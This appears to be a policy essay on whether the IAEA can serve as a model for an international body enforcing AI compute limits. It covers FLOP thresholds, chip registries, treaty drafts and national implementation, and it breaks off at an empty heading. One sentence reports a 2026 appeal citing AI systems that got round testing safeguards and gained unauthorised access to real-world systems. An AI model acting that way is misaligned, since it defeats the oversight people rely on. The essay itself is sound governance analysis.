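# The IAEA as a Model for an International Body Overseeing AI Compute Limits

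## What is the IAEA, and what would its counterpart for AI compute do?

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is an intergovernmental organisation in Vienna that promotes the peaceful use of nuclear energy and checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Its inspectors visit enrichment plants, reactors and fuel stores, measure the material there and compare the results with what the state has declared. These reports, measurements and inspections are together called safeguards. Most of this work follows from the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which 191 states have joined.

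Since 2023, company executives, researchers and heads of government have proposed an institution like the IAEA for artificial intelligence. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to compute, meaning the processing power that trains and runs AI systems and the chips that supply it. The paper proposes an international oversight body, modeled partly on the IAEA, to help keep AI training below an agreed ceiling. How well the IAEA serves as a model depends on what it does in practice, and its powers are narrower than its reputation suggests.

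### The agency and the treaty

President Eisenhower proposed the IAEA to the UN General Assembly in December 1953, and its founding document, the Statute, entered into force in 1957. The NPT did not enter into force until 1970. In the years between, the agency applied safeguards only to the particular reactors or fuel that a government agreed to place under them. India, Pakistan and Israel belong to the IAEA but have never joined the NPT.

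The IAEA already had inspectors and working practices when states agreed on who could have nuclear weapons, so nobody had to negotiate the limits and build the inspectorate at the same time. A body overseeing AI compute could in principle start the same way. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that a registry of advanced chips could begin with voluntary cooperation, before any binding law. The nuclear precedent is less encouraging about speed, since the Non-Proliferation Treaty came thirteen years after the IAEA's Statute.

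The NPT defines nuclear-weapon states as those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967, namely the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. Every other member promises not to make or acquire nuclear weapons and agrees to conclude a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA, covering all its nuclear material in peaceful use. In exchange, these states keep the right to civilian nuclear technology and can expect help with it. Al Ramiah and colleagues list energy, medical isotopes and food irradiation among the benefits. Article VI commits all parties, including the five nuclear-weapon states, to negotiate in good faith on nuclear disarmament.

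Some of these promises are easier to check than others. Inspectors can weigh uranium, but no one inspects whether states negotiate in good faith, and Article VI sets no date by which the five nuclear-weapon states must disarm. When Al Ramiah and colleagues apply the bargain to AI, they keep the exchange of restraint for access: states accept limits on dangerous capabilities and receive safe use of beneficial ones. They leave out any equivalent of Article VI. The omission matters because a universal ceiling on training runs would bind the leading AI states from its first day, whereas the NPT let the leading nuclear states join with their arsenals intact. The states whose consent matters most would therefore have to accept more than the five did when they joined the treaty.

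The agency has little power over offenders. Its 35-member Board of Governors can find that a state has failed to comply, but Wasil (2024) points out in *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?* that the IAEA does not itself punish anyone. It inspects, weighs evidence and makes recommendations to the UN Security Council and to member states. The agency does have a standing presence where the material is. Accascina (2026) stresses in *UN Approaching AI From Wrong Side* that it works inside nuclear facilities, which gives countries with no nuclear programme an assurance that none of them could produce alone.

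### How to count compute

The basic unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on a computer. The total number of FLOP in a training run measures its size. FLOPS, with a capital S, measures the speed of a chip or a cluster of chips in operations per second. The two are easy to confuse, but a limit in FLOP restricts the size of a calculation, however long it takes, while a limit in FLOPS restricts the capacity of a data center, whatever its owner uses it for.

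Chips differ in speed, so analysts convert counts of them into H100-equivalents, using Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, as the yardstick. The H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second in the 16-bit number format common in AI training, and a chip three times as fast counts as three. The conversion is rough because it depends on the number format and ignores how quickly a chip can fetch data from memory or exchange data with its neighbours. Al Ramiah and colleagues find these last two factors too complex and variable to be the main trigger for a pause, so they reserve them for secondary checks.

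One calculation connects chips with training runs. Take a chip that can do 10¹⁵ operations a second, and suppose that training uses 40% of that capacity, since chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for each other. Ninety days contain about 7.8 million seconds, which gives

10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3.1 × 10²¹ FLOP per chip.

A run of 10²⁶ FLOP then needs about 32,000 such chips for 90 days, and a run of 10²⁵ FLOP needs about 3,200 for the same period. The larger run needs only 16,000 chips if the developer takes 180 days, so a limit on chips does not by itself cap the size of a run.

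The same arithmetic shows that two figures that often appear together in policy debates are far from equally strict. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite 10²⁰ FLOPS for a cluster's capacity and 10²⁵ FLOP for a training run as numbers common in regulatory proposals. A cluster of 10²⁰ FLOPS amounts to 100,000 H100-equivalents. At 40% use, it would pass 10²⁵ FLOP in about three days and 10²⁶ FLOP in about 29.

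A compute limit forbids developers to exceed a set amount of compute, while a reporting threshold only imposes duties on those who exceed it. Under the European Union's AI Act, a company that trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP must notify the European Commission and, as a rule, meet extra safety obligations, but it may then put the model on the market. President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required reports on training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP but likewise set no cap on compute.

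Al Ramiah and colleagues cite both as groundwork for their proposal. Both are good evidence that lawmakers can write a FLOP figure into a rule, but no evidence that a government can stop a training run at that figure. The paper calls 10²⁵ FLOP a "ceiling" in one passage, but the figure is a threshold, because a developer may cross it and then face closer scrutiny.

### The Pause Button

The proposal came out of AI Safety Camp, a programme that supports research projects on AI risk, and one of its eight authors, Joep Meindertsma, belongs to the campaign group PauseAI. Its authors want a pause and set out what one would require. They say openly that they do not assume the political will, the institutions or the mature technology exist yet.

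Al Ramiah and colleagues focus on training because oversight of deployment begins only once a dangerous model exists. They also doubt that tests for dangerous capabilities could trigger oversight, since a test can miss a failure that nobody thought to look for. Compute is an indirect measure of danger, but a regulator can count it before a training run ends. Its weakness, they concede, is that better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given capability. Any fixed threshold will therefore become outdated, and someone must have the authority to revise it.

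They sort their measures, most of which come from earlier work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation in California, by the place where each takes hold:

- Technical measures act on the hardware. A chip could count its own operations and stop at a cap, equipment could restrict how many chips work together, and a secure processor could encrypt a finished model so that nobody can release it without a key.
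- Traceability measures produce information. They include tracking of chipmaking equipment, the compute supply registry (an international record of AI chips made, their specifications and their buyers), a chain of custody for each chip after manufacture, and identity checks on customers who rent large amounts of computing from cloud companies.
- Regulatory measures restrict supply. Production quotas would cap how many high-performance chips a country or manufacturer may make, and export controls would decide who abroad may buy them.

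Every measure in the list has to go through the same cycle, which Al Ramiah and colleagues call governance, enforcement and verification. Governance means setting the rule, enforcement means making people follow it, and verification means checking afterwards whether they did. They compare this to income tax, where a tax code defines what people owe, employers withhold it from wages, and auditors look at the books later. Enforcement can also be reactive, as when a tax office collects arrears or a regulator seizes illicit chips.

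Offline licensing, one of the technical measures, shows how the cycle would work. A national regulator or treaty body licenses a chip to perform a set number of operations. The chip's firmware counts them and shuts the chip down, or slows it severely, when it reaches the limit. The owner must then apply for a new licence, which the authority can refuse if, for instance, the chip has moved to a prohibited country. The chip wouldn't need an internet connection, since the licence can arrive on physical media. Al Ramiah and colleagues expect a firmware version could be ready within a year, but they rate its resistance to tampering as low. Sealed hardware that would resist a well-funded opponent needs several more years of research.

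A large part of the Pause Button has no counterpart at the IAEA, which can seal a container and point a camera at it but cannot stop uranium from fissioning once a quota is used up. If chips could enforce a limit on their own, the oversight body would depend less on inspectors than the IAEA does, and more on whoever designs the chips and holds the licence keys. Until such hardware exists, the body would have to work with records, audits and national law, for which the IAEA is a natural model.

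### Three functions, and how many of them the IAEA performs

Al Ramiah and colleagues treat the IAEA as one of four precedents. The others are the Chemical Weapons Convention, the American vaccine programme Operation Warp Speed, and the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which 42 states coordinate export controls on arms and on goods with both civilian and military uses. They describe the IAEA as the technical body that "interprets, implements, and helps enforce" the commitments states make under the NPT, with national governments carrying out much of the work.

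Of those verbs, "implements" is the most clearly accurate, since the agency does run inspections, cameras, environmental sampling and material accountancy (checking declared stocks and movements of nuclear material against measurements). "Interprets" is accurate within the limits set by the Board and the member states. "Helps enforce" is fair only if "helps" is emphasized, because the agency depends on the Security Council, as Wasil describes.

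They move directly from this description to the AI case. By analogy, a global oversight body would implement and coordinate production quotas, export controls and a compute supply registry, thereby limiting how many chips manufacturers make and where the chips go. The analogy covers one of these functions.

| Function of the oversight body | Does the IAEA do this for nuclear material? | Main precedent that Al Ramiah and colleagues use |
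|---|---|---|
| Compute supply registry: record chips, specifications and buyers | Yes, in a related form: it keeps accounts of declared material and checks them | IAEA safeguards and the Nuclear Suppliers Group |
| Production quotas: coordinate ceilings on chip output | No: it sets no quota for how much uranium a state may mine or enrich | The US Drug Enforcement Administration and the oil exporters' group OPEC |
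| Export controls: define which chips need approval, and for which buyers | No: national governments license exports | The Wassenaar Arrangement |

The right-hand column shows the limits of the IAEA as a model. For quotas and export controls, Al Ramiah and colleagues borrow instead from a drug regulator, an oil cartel and an export-control club. Even the registry is based partly on the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which is separate from the IAEA and consists of exporting states that agree on common guidelines for nuclear exports.

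They also divide the work among several bodies. A "Chip Producers Alliance" might coordinate the quotas. A "Global AI Oversight Council" under the G7, the OECD or the UN would define the export rules. A technical organisation modelled on the IAEA or the satellite consortium Intelsat, perhaps with no formal authority over states, would keep the custody records. The single overseer in the IAEA passage is therefore more a rough idea than a detailed plan.

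An organisation that decided how many chips the world may produce, helped settle who may buy them, and audited the results would hold more power than states have ever given the IAEA. Arguably, the agency's measurements are credible partly because it has no say in how large a civilian programme a state may run. A compute body with all three functions could not claim the same independence from the figures it checked. The lack of a nuclear precedent does not make quotas impossible, however, and the details can be left to negotiators.

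### The "IAEA for AI" since 2023

The phrase is older than the Pause Button and has usually meant something milder. In May 2023, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI wrote that the world would probably need something like an IAEA for superintelligence, with authority to inspect and audit projects above a threshold of capability or of resources such as compute. A month later, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, said he favoured an AI agency inspired by the IAEA.

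Proposals multiplied that year. Maas and Villalobos reviewed 49 of them in *International AI Institutions* (2023) and sorted them into seven models, from scientific panels to bodies that enforce restrictions. They mention the IAEA as an example of an institution that combines functions, but warn that people who draw analogies with organisations from decades ago may underestimate how much global governance has changed since. States now tend to apply existing rules and institutions to new problems, and the United States has shifted towards non-binding agreements.

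At the end of 2024, Wasil identified four IAEA functions that earlier writers had wanted to copy for AI: safety standards, monitoring with inspections, emergency response and information sharing. He noted that some proposals would have the new body monitor advanced chips as the IAEA monitors uranium. One of his doubts was whether an AI body would start under similar conditions, since the atomic bombs of 1945 had made the danger plain before the IAEA existed, while AI experts still disagreed about whether and when comparable threats would appear.

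On 21 September 2026, the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, launched an appeal signed by 22 political leaders, including themselves. The appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), refers to AI systems that have got round testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems. It asks UN member states to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states "when capability thresholds are crossed".

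The appeal's sponsors had the IAEA in mind, though the text does not mention it. Støre made the comparison, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). According to the Romanian outlet DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*, Stubb told Politico that he would personally prefer an IAEA-like structure within the UN, but wanted to keep other options open so that nobody would reject the body merely for its link to the UN. The appeal is not binding and creates no agency, and the United States, China, Britain and France had not signed it, as Hindustan Times noted in *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*. Russia had not signed either, so the appeal lacked all five of the NPT's nuclear-weapon states, including the two countries that lead in AI.

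The IAEA's own director general, Rafael Grossi, opposed global control of AI in a July 2026 interview with the Russian news agency RIA Novosti, *Гросси выступил против глобального контроля над искусственным интеллектом* (2026). In October, Vadim Kozyulin of Russia's Diplomatic Academy told Lenta.ru in *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026) that an AI counterpart of the IAEA was unlikely because the technology's spread is hard to control. That objection has more force against models than against chips. Anyone who holds a finished model can copy the file, but advanced chips come from a supply chain with few suppliers at its critical points, which is the main reason for building a regime on compute.

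Accascina makes the opposite complaint, that the UN has focused on the uses of AI and has no technical staff where companies build it. However, Accascina's essay proposes international evaluation of models, with no cap on chips. Guterres's latest request is broader and vaguer. In Barbados on 23 November 2026, he asked states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risk management with independent oversight within a year, according to The Times of Israel's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). At the close of the summit there, he told reporters that it had called for states to begin discussions, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*.

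Neither the September appeal nor the request from Barbados includes a ceiling on compute, so a government could support both and still reject every quota in the Pause Button. The next events on the UN calendar are an informal plenary of the General Assembly on 15 December 2026 and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in May 2027, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*

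## Who interprets the nuclear rules, and who would interpret limits on compute?

Al Ramiah and colleagues are about half right when they describe the IAEA's first task as interpreting what states promised in the NPT. The agency interprets the safeguards agreements it concludes with individual states, but it has no authority over most of the treaty, to which it is not a party. Governments disagree, for example, about whether Article IV gives every member a right to enrich uranium and whether the American nuclear bombs stationed in Europe are compatible with Article I. The IAEA has ruled on neither question. The parties interpret the treaty themselves, through their own conduct and at the review conferences they hold every five years.

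Who interprets the rules would matter even more for a compute limit, because the limit consists largely of a number. Somebody has to decide which operations count towards 10²⁴ or 10²⁵ FLOP, and somebody has to lower the figure when better algorithms make it too generous. Who makes these decisions depends on which legal text contains the number.

### From the treaty down to the single plant

Article III of the NPT establishes the duty to accept safeguards but leaves the terms to "an agreement to be negotiated and concluded" with the IAEA, a phrase the agency repeats at the start of its *Standard Text of an Agreement*. It does not specify how often inspectors may visit or which records an operator must keep. The article would be very hard to change, and the parties have never amended the treaty.

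Below the treaty, the IAEA's own Statute authorises the agency to "establish and administer safeguards" and to apply them to a state's nuclear activities when that state asks. The agency can therefore write safeguards rules but cannot impose them. In 1965 the Board, on its own authority, provisionally approved a rulebook called *The Agency's Revised Safeguards System*. The 1968 version appears in the NPT Briefing Book's *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026). That version's provisions bind a state only once a safeguards agreement incorporates them. A state with an older agreement keeps the older rules unless every state in that agreement asks for the new ones.

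After the NPT entered into force, the IAEA's Board wanted a common model for safeguards agreements with the treaty's members. A committee drafted the model comprehensive safeguards agreement, which the IAEA published as INFCIRC/153. Each state concludes its own version with the agency, and both must agree to any amendment. The model leaves working details to "subsidiary arrangements", which the state and the agency can change without amending the agreement. These contain general rules on deadlines and reporting formats, plus a facility attachment for each plant that specifies where inspectors measure and what the operator reports.

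| Layer | Who agrees to it | How it changes |
|---|---|---|
| NPT | The treaty's parties | A majority of parties, including all five nuclear-weapon states and every party then on the IAEA's Board |
| IAEA Statute | IAEA member states | Two-thirds of the votes in the General Conference, then acceptance by two-thirds of all members |
| Comprehensive safeguards agreement | One state and the IAEA, with the Board's approval | Consent of both sides |
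| Subsidiary arrangements and facility attachments | One state and the IAEA's secretariat | Consent of both sides, usually by an exchange of letters |

If a state and the agency disagree about what a safeguards agreement means, they first consult each other. The state can then put the question to the Board and take part in the discussion. If that fails, either side can go to a panel of three arbitrators, whose decision binds both. Under INFCIRC/153, however, no tribunal can review a Board finding that the agency cannot verify that no diversion has taken place. After such a finding, the Board may report the state to the UN Security Council.

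The Board thus makes the final decision on whether inspectors have seen enough, but arbitrators can overrule it on what most clauses mean. The Board's finding covers only the safeguards agreement. The NPT's parties and the Security Council judge whether the state has also broken that treaty.

### The Board has no veto

The outgoing Board fills 13 of the Board's 35 seats with states it designates as the most advanced in nuclear technology, worldwide or in their region. The General Conference, in which every IAEA member sits, elects the other 22 for two-year terms, eleven each year. In September 2025 it elected Belgium, Chile, Saudi Arabia and eight others (IAEA, 2025).

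Each governor has one vote, and a simple majority of those present and voting decides most questions. The *Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency* requires a two-thirds majority for the budget. The quorum is two-thirds of the Board, or 24 governors. Abstentions do not count as votes, so if 24 governors came and ten abstained, eight could in theory carry a decision. In practice, the Board seeks consensus where it can.

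The Director General leads the IAEA's secretariat, including its inspectors and lawyers, and the *Rules and Procedures of the Board of Governors* place the Director General under the Board's authority and control. The Board generally meets five times a year, approves each safeguards agreement and appoints the Director General with the General Conference's approval, according to the agency's page on its *Board of Governors*. The secretariat's technical interpretation of the rules therefore stands only as long as a majority of governments on the Board tolerates it.

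The Board's membership has been disputed since before the agency existed. In *A Long and Tiresome Journey*, Mayhew (2026) traces its growth from 23 members to 35, with the last expansion taking effect by 1973. The General Conference approved a further expansion to 43 in 1999, but it is still not in force. The IAEA explains that two-thirds of all members must accept the change, and the number needed grows as the agency admits new members. Mayhew also counts 12 member states that cannot serve on the Board because they belong to no regional group. The founders of a compute body should expect their first allocation of seats to last for decades.

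### What the Board could change after Iraq

Iraq had a comprehensive safeguards agreement, and IAEA inspectors regularly checked its declared reactor fuel. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors with a Security Council mandate found a large secret programme to enrich uranium. Part of it was at Tuwaitha, a site the IAEA had been visiting. INFCIRC/153 limits inspectors' access on routine inspections to the records and the "strategic points" listed in the subsidiary arrangements, so they could visit for years without entering the neighbouring buildings.

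Yet the agreement had always covered "all source or special fissionable material in all peaceful nuclear activities" of the state, declared or not. The IAEA had concentrated on whether declared material was still there, and much less on whether the declaration was complete. In February 1992 the Board confirmed that safeguards extend to material that a state should have declared but did not. It also reaffirmed the agency's right to special inspections, which go beyond routine visits and can cover additional locations. The Board changed what the agency looked for by interpreting the existing agreement, without any state signing a new one.

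Interpretation could extend the agency's authority only so far. A special inspection of an additional location still needs the state's agreement, and if the state refuses, the question goes to the Board. North Korea refused one in 1993. The secretariat also wanted information that no clause of INFCIRC/153 covered, and that model agreement explicitly excludes uranium mining and ore processing. In a review known as Programme 93+2, the agency separated the measures it could take under existing agreements, such as collecting environmental samples where inspectors already had access, from those that required new consent from states.

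The second group became the model Additional Protocol, which the Board approved in May 1997. A state that accepts it reports on uranium mines, on the manufacture of centrifuge parts and on fuel-cycle research that involves no nuclear material. Inspectors can also visit more places, usually at 24 hours' notice. An IAEA brochure describes the aim as credible assurance about "the absence of undeclared material and activities". The protocol is voluntary. More than 140 states have brought one into force, but Argentina, Brazil and Egypt have not.

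If a compute treaty plainly required states to declare every large cluster, an oversight body could insist on complete declarations from the first day. Negotiators would have to secure a separate right to enter warehouses where nobody has declared any chips, and they would have to do so at the start, because the body could not later derive that right by interpreting a duty to report.

### A deadline that Iran accepted and then abandoned

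INFCIRC/153 requires a state to hand over design information on a new plant as early as possible before nuclear material enters it. Code 3.1 of the subsidiary arrangements sets the exact deadline. In the standard text of 1976, this was 180 days before the material arrives, when a plant is practically finished. In 1992, as part of its response to Iraq, the Board made the deadline earlier, so that it falls when a state decides to build. The safeguards agreements did not change, and the agency asked each state to accept the new text by letter.

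Iran, whose *Agreement between Iran and the International Atomic Energy Agency* dates from 1974, accepted the new text in February 2003. In March 2007 it announced that it was returning to the 1976 text, arguing that its parliament had never ratified the change. The IAEA replied that Iran could not do this alone, because subsidiary arrangements change only by agreement. In September 2009 Iran disclosed that it was building an enrichment plant inside a mountain at Fordow. It should have reported the plant years earlier under the new text, but could argue that it was still on time under the old one.

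The agency's legal adviser had told the Board that March that Iran's conduct was inconsistent with its subsidiary arrangements. But he found it difficult to call Iran's use of the older deadline a breach of the safeguards agreement itself, because the agency had long accepted that deadline as satisfying the same article. Iran applied the new text again under the 2015 nuclear deal and stopped in February 2021.

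By changing a rule by letter, the IAEA avoided spending many years renegotiating every agreement. But this also gave Iran an argument against the change that it would not have had against an amendment it had ratified. A compute body that changed its thresholds by administrative notice would run the same risk with stronger states than Iran.

### The submarine exemption

Paragraph 14 of INFCIRC/153 lets a state take nuclear material out of safeguards for a military use that the NPT does not forbid, such as fueling a submarine reactor. The state must inform the agency of the activity, promise not to use the material for weapons while it is outside safeguards, and agree with the agency on the period or circumstances in which safeguards will not apply. It must also keep the agency informed of the total quantity and composition of the unsafeguarded material. The agency's consent covers only timing,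 procedures and reporting, and does not involve approving the military activity or having access to its secrets.

No state has yet used the exemption. Australia may be the first, through AUKUS, the partnership in which the United States and Britain are to help it acquire nuclear-powered submarines. The disagreement is over who speaks for "the Agency" when it agrees to such an arrangement. In the *AUKUS partners' statement to the IAEA Board of Governors, 15 September 2023* (2023), the three governments said Australia and the IAEA would discuss the terms confidentially, and the arrangement would then go to the Board for "appropriate action". In *Nuclear safeguards AUKUS statement to the IAEA Board of Governors* (2024), they argued that the Board had already given the Director General authority.

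China wants a wider debate and has pressed for a separate item on the agenda of the IAEA Board of Governors. The AUKUS partners complained in their *Nuclear safeguards AUKUS statement to the IAEA Board of Governors September 2025* (2025) that such an item "falsely implies an active compliance problem". By March 2026, when they gave the *AUKUS Partners' Trilateral Update* (2026), the Director General had issued four reports on the programme. The Australian Permanent Mission in Vienna has rejected any suggestion that the Board will be bypassed. But "appropriate action" could mean that the Board votes to approve the arrangement or just takes note of it.

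In June 2026 the talks were still going on, according to the Australian Permanent Mission in Vienna. The mission told the Board that the three governments' agreement on naval propulsion, in force since January 2025, allows the transfer of nuclear material to Australia only once the arrangement with the IAEA is in place.

South Korea now has submarine plans as well, and Rauf (2026) argues that the revised Code 3.1 already obliges it to report them to the IAEA. If he is right, a rule the Board adopted because of secret enrichment plants in Iraq now governs how early an American ally must disclose a naval programme.

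This kind of exemption would be more dangerous for compute. Naval fuel spends years inside a reactor core, and a state would have to remove and process it before using it in a bomb. A model trained in a military data center is a file that can be copied and used elsewhere. If negotiators let armed forces withdraw chips from monitoring, the limit would apply only to the chips a government chose to call civilian.

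### Which text should hold the number?

The figures in the nuclear rules are set at several levels. The NPT doesn't specify how much plutonium matters. INFCIRC/153, the model safeguards agreement, refers to "significant quantities" without defining them, and the IAEA, on expert advice, uses eight kilograms as its working figure for plutonium. Other figures are in the model agreement itself, and the Board is responsible for them. For example, a state can have up to one kilogram of plutonium or highly enriched uranium exempted from safeguards, or more if the Board raises the limit for all states.

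The model agreement even limits the agency's own inspections. At a plant that handles plutonium, inspectors may spend at most 30 × √E person-days a year on routine inspections, where E is the stock or yearly throughput in "effective kilograms", which for plutonium are the same as kilograms. This maximum can't be less than one and a half person-years. A plant with 900 kilograms would get up to 900 person-days. The agency and the state can agree on a different maximum if the Board finds the change reasonable.

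A compute agreement could follow the same pattern. The treaty would contain the voting rules and the duty to stay below the ceiling. An annex would specify the ceiling in FLOP and the method of counting. The technical staff would manage the reporting forms and determine how many H100-equivalents each new chip represents.

The method of counting compute deserves as much attention as the limit itself. Suppose a developer uses 5 × 10²³ FLOP to run an existing model that writes training texts, then 6 × 10²³ FLOP to train a new model on them. The developer has broken a limit of 10²⁴ only if the overseeing body counts both steps, which total 1.1 × 10²⁴. The preamble to the EU's AI Act lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count. Developers are likely to shift work into whatever category the rules leave out, so technical staff allowed to settle such questions would have considerable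 power even if they could not change the limit.

### The thresholds already in law

The EU also offers the clearest example of a compute threshold that an executive can change. Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to pose a systemic risk. The European Commission can amend that figure by delegated act, a rule that EU lawmakers authorise it to adopt by itself. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite this as a way to revise thresholds without full approval by Parliament. Lawmakers still keep considerable control, because either Parliament or the Council of member states can block a delegated act within three months, extend that period to six, or revoke the Commission's power.

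The European Commission can designate a model below 10²⁵ FLOP as posing a systemic risk, and a company whose model is above that threshold can argue that the model does not. Setting the threshold too high or too low therefore does limited damage. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on transparency for frontier developers, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP. Only the legislature can change that figure, though a state department must recommend updates every year.

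Neither law prohibits a training run, so it is easier to let officials revise the reporting threshold, which affects a company's paperwork. Revising a ceiling on compute would determine whether the company may build its next model, and for the United States or China that is a question of national power.

### How fast a fixed limit loses force

An influential 2024 study of language models by Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given capability about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. This is roughly a threefold fall each year, the figure MIRI's researchers use. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take about 10²³ in two years and 10²² in a little over four. Across Ho's range, that hundredfold fall could take from just under three years to nearly eight.

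Later work suggests that a single rate of algorithmic progress is too simple. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues ran small experiments on many of the improvements made between 2012 and 2023. Together with other innovations from the literature, these improvements explained less than a 100-fold gain in efficiency, while the earlier estimate implied 22,000-fold. Most of the gap came from the switch to the transformer, the network design behind current language models, whose advantage grows with the size of the training run. They conclude that progress for small models has been far slower than people assumed. If so, a low compute limit may stay effective for longer than the average rate implies and a high one for less time, though future inventions may not follow the same pattern.

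Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that an expert panel use broad capability tests to choose a new compute threshold. When a model matches an earlier result with less compute, the panel would adjust the threshold. The tests only need to measure how much compute a known level of performance now takes, not identify every danger. Many companies do not publish how much compute their models used, so an oversight body would need a right to that information.

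### A draft with two vetoes

Proposals for such a treaty date back at least to *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), which borrowed from the NPT and the Chemical Weapons Convention. The most detailed attempt since then is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI's Technical Governance Team. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt the development of AI far beyond human ability, possibly for decades. Scher and colleagues present their numbers as guesses and acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not exist.

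| Rule | Figure (FLOP) | What happens above it | Who may change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Transparency and reporting duties | The state legislature |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Notification and, as a rule, extra safety duties | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects |
| Scher and colleagues: new models | 10²⁴ | Prohibition | The Director-General for 30 days, then the United States and China together |
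| Scher and colleagues: further training of models that predate the agreement | 10²³ | Prohibition | The same |
| Scher and colleagues: smaller runs | 10²² | Prior approval and monitoring | The same |

The prohibition would immediately rule out training runs of a size that developers already carry out. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in late 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues deliberately set the ceiling below these models to leave a margin for better algorithms. Any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. Running continuously in an 8-bit number format at 50% utilization, 16 H100s would reach 10²² FLOP in about a week but would need two years to reach 10²⁴, so small unmonitored clusters could do little harm.

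Two bodies would run the agreement that Scher and colleagues propose: an Executive Council and a Coalition Technical Body. The Council, whose only members at first would be the United States and China, would decide by consensus. It would appoint the Technical Body's Director-General, and each Council member could veto the Technical Body's actions. Scher and colleagues write that the Council emulates "the NPT's Board of Governors", but the NPT has no board. The Council is not much like the IAEA's Board either, because no member of that Board has a veto.

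The Technical Body would also have powers that the IAEA's secretariat lacks. The 1968 rulebook in the NPT Briefing Book forbids the agency to ask a state to stop building or operating a plant unless the Board explicitly decides that it should. The Technical Body could order a pause in a training run whose results looked worrying. It would also keep a list of approved AI methods, and runs above 10²² FLOP could use only those. These runs would need written approval from both American and Chinese on-site inspectors.

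Most day-to-day interpretation would therefore fall to two governments. Other countries might attend the Council's debates by invitation, but they would have no vote, even on rules that bind their own companies. The plan is realistic in one respect, since no limit would work without the United States and China. It is less clear whether India, France or Japan would accept a weaker position than they have at the IAEA. Scher and colleagues expect other countries to join because of the two powers' influence and for benefits such as access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses.

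*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), is a more traditional version, also from MIRI's circle. It has the same FLOP figures but a Council of 15. The five permanent members of the Security Council have seats without a veto, and all parties elect the other ten. If the Council cannot agree on a new threshold within 24 hours, a majority decides. Under both versions, thresholds can be changed without amending the treaty.

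### Speed against consent

In both drafts, the Director-General can change a threshold immediately if waiting would pose a security risk, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it. Where the United States and China each have a veto, either can restore the old threshold by refusing approval. Because a fixed threshold becomes more permissive every year as algorithms improve, a government that wanted a looser limit could get one by blocking every reduction.

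Majority voting would remove the obstacle, but the United States or China could then be outvoted on a tighter compute ceiling for its whole industry, and either could respond by leaving. The IAEA's Board sets no such ceiling, so its majority votes are easier to accept.

The Chemical Weapons Convention takes a middle course. Technical changes to its annexes take effect if the treaty's executive council recommends them and no member objects within 90 days. If a member objects, the conference of all members decides. In November 2019, that conference added the Novichok family of nerve agents to the list of controlled chemicals by consensus. The change took effect in June 2020, more than two years after the Salisbury poisonings that prompted it. If the compute needed for a given capability fell by two-thirds each year, it would have fallen to about a twelfth in that time.

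Negotiators could instead make reduction the default. The treaty would lower the ceiling at a fixed rate, perhaps by half each year, and the Council could vote to slow or stop the decline. States would consent once, to the whole schedule, and a veto would then preserve the limit instead of weakening it. If algorithms improved more slowly than expected, however, the ceiling would fall too far and restrict harmless work. A falling FLOP limit would also eventually cover machines that ordinary companies and universities own.

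Scher and colleagues want to slow the erosion of the limit by restricting research into more efficient training. They worry that otherwise even consumer computers would become dangerous, and that nobody could monitor those in an acceptable way. Keeping the limit stable would then depend on officials deciding which research to forbid, a judgement far easier to dispute than a count of operations. A falling ceiling looks easier to administer and to appeal against than research restrictions, though it does nothing about a sudden breakthrough. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone was worth about two years of ordinary progress.

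Any revision also needs a rule for training runs already under way. Under the IAEA's old rulebook, existing agreements kept the terms their parties had signed. The same rule for compute would let a developer finish a 90-day run already under way under the old ceiling, but would give every developer a reason to start early whenever a reduction was on the agenda.

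## How can global rules be carried out by national governments?

A treaty that caps training runs would bind the governments that join it, but private companies own most of the chips. Industry led 32 of the 35 most significant machine-learning breakthroughs of 2022 (Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio, 2024, *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance*). Each government would therefore have to turn its treaty commitments into national rules that bind companies, with officials to check compliance and penalties large enough to deter violations.

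Private firms run many of the plants that the IAEA inspects. The agency leaves most of the checking to national authorities and then measures some of the nuclear material itself. According to an IAEA article, the committee that designed NPT safeguards in 1970 wanted each state to have a national organisation that would, as far as possible, lay the foundations for international checks. A compute limit would need a similar division of labour, but officials would have far less time to act.

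### What every state must do

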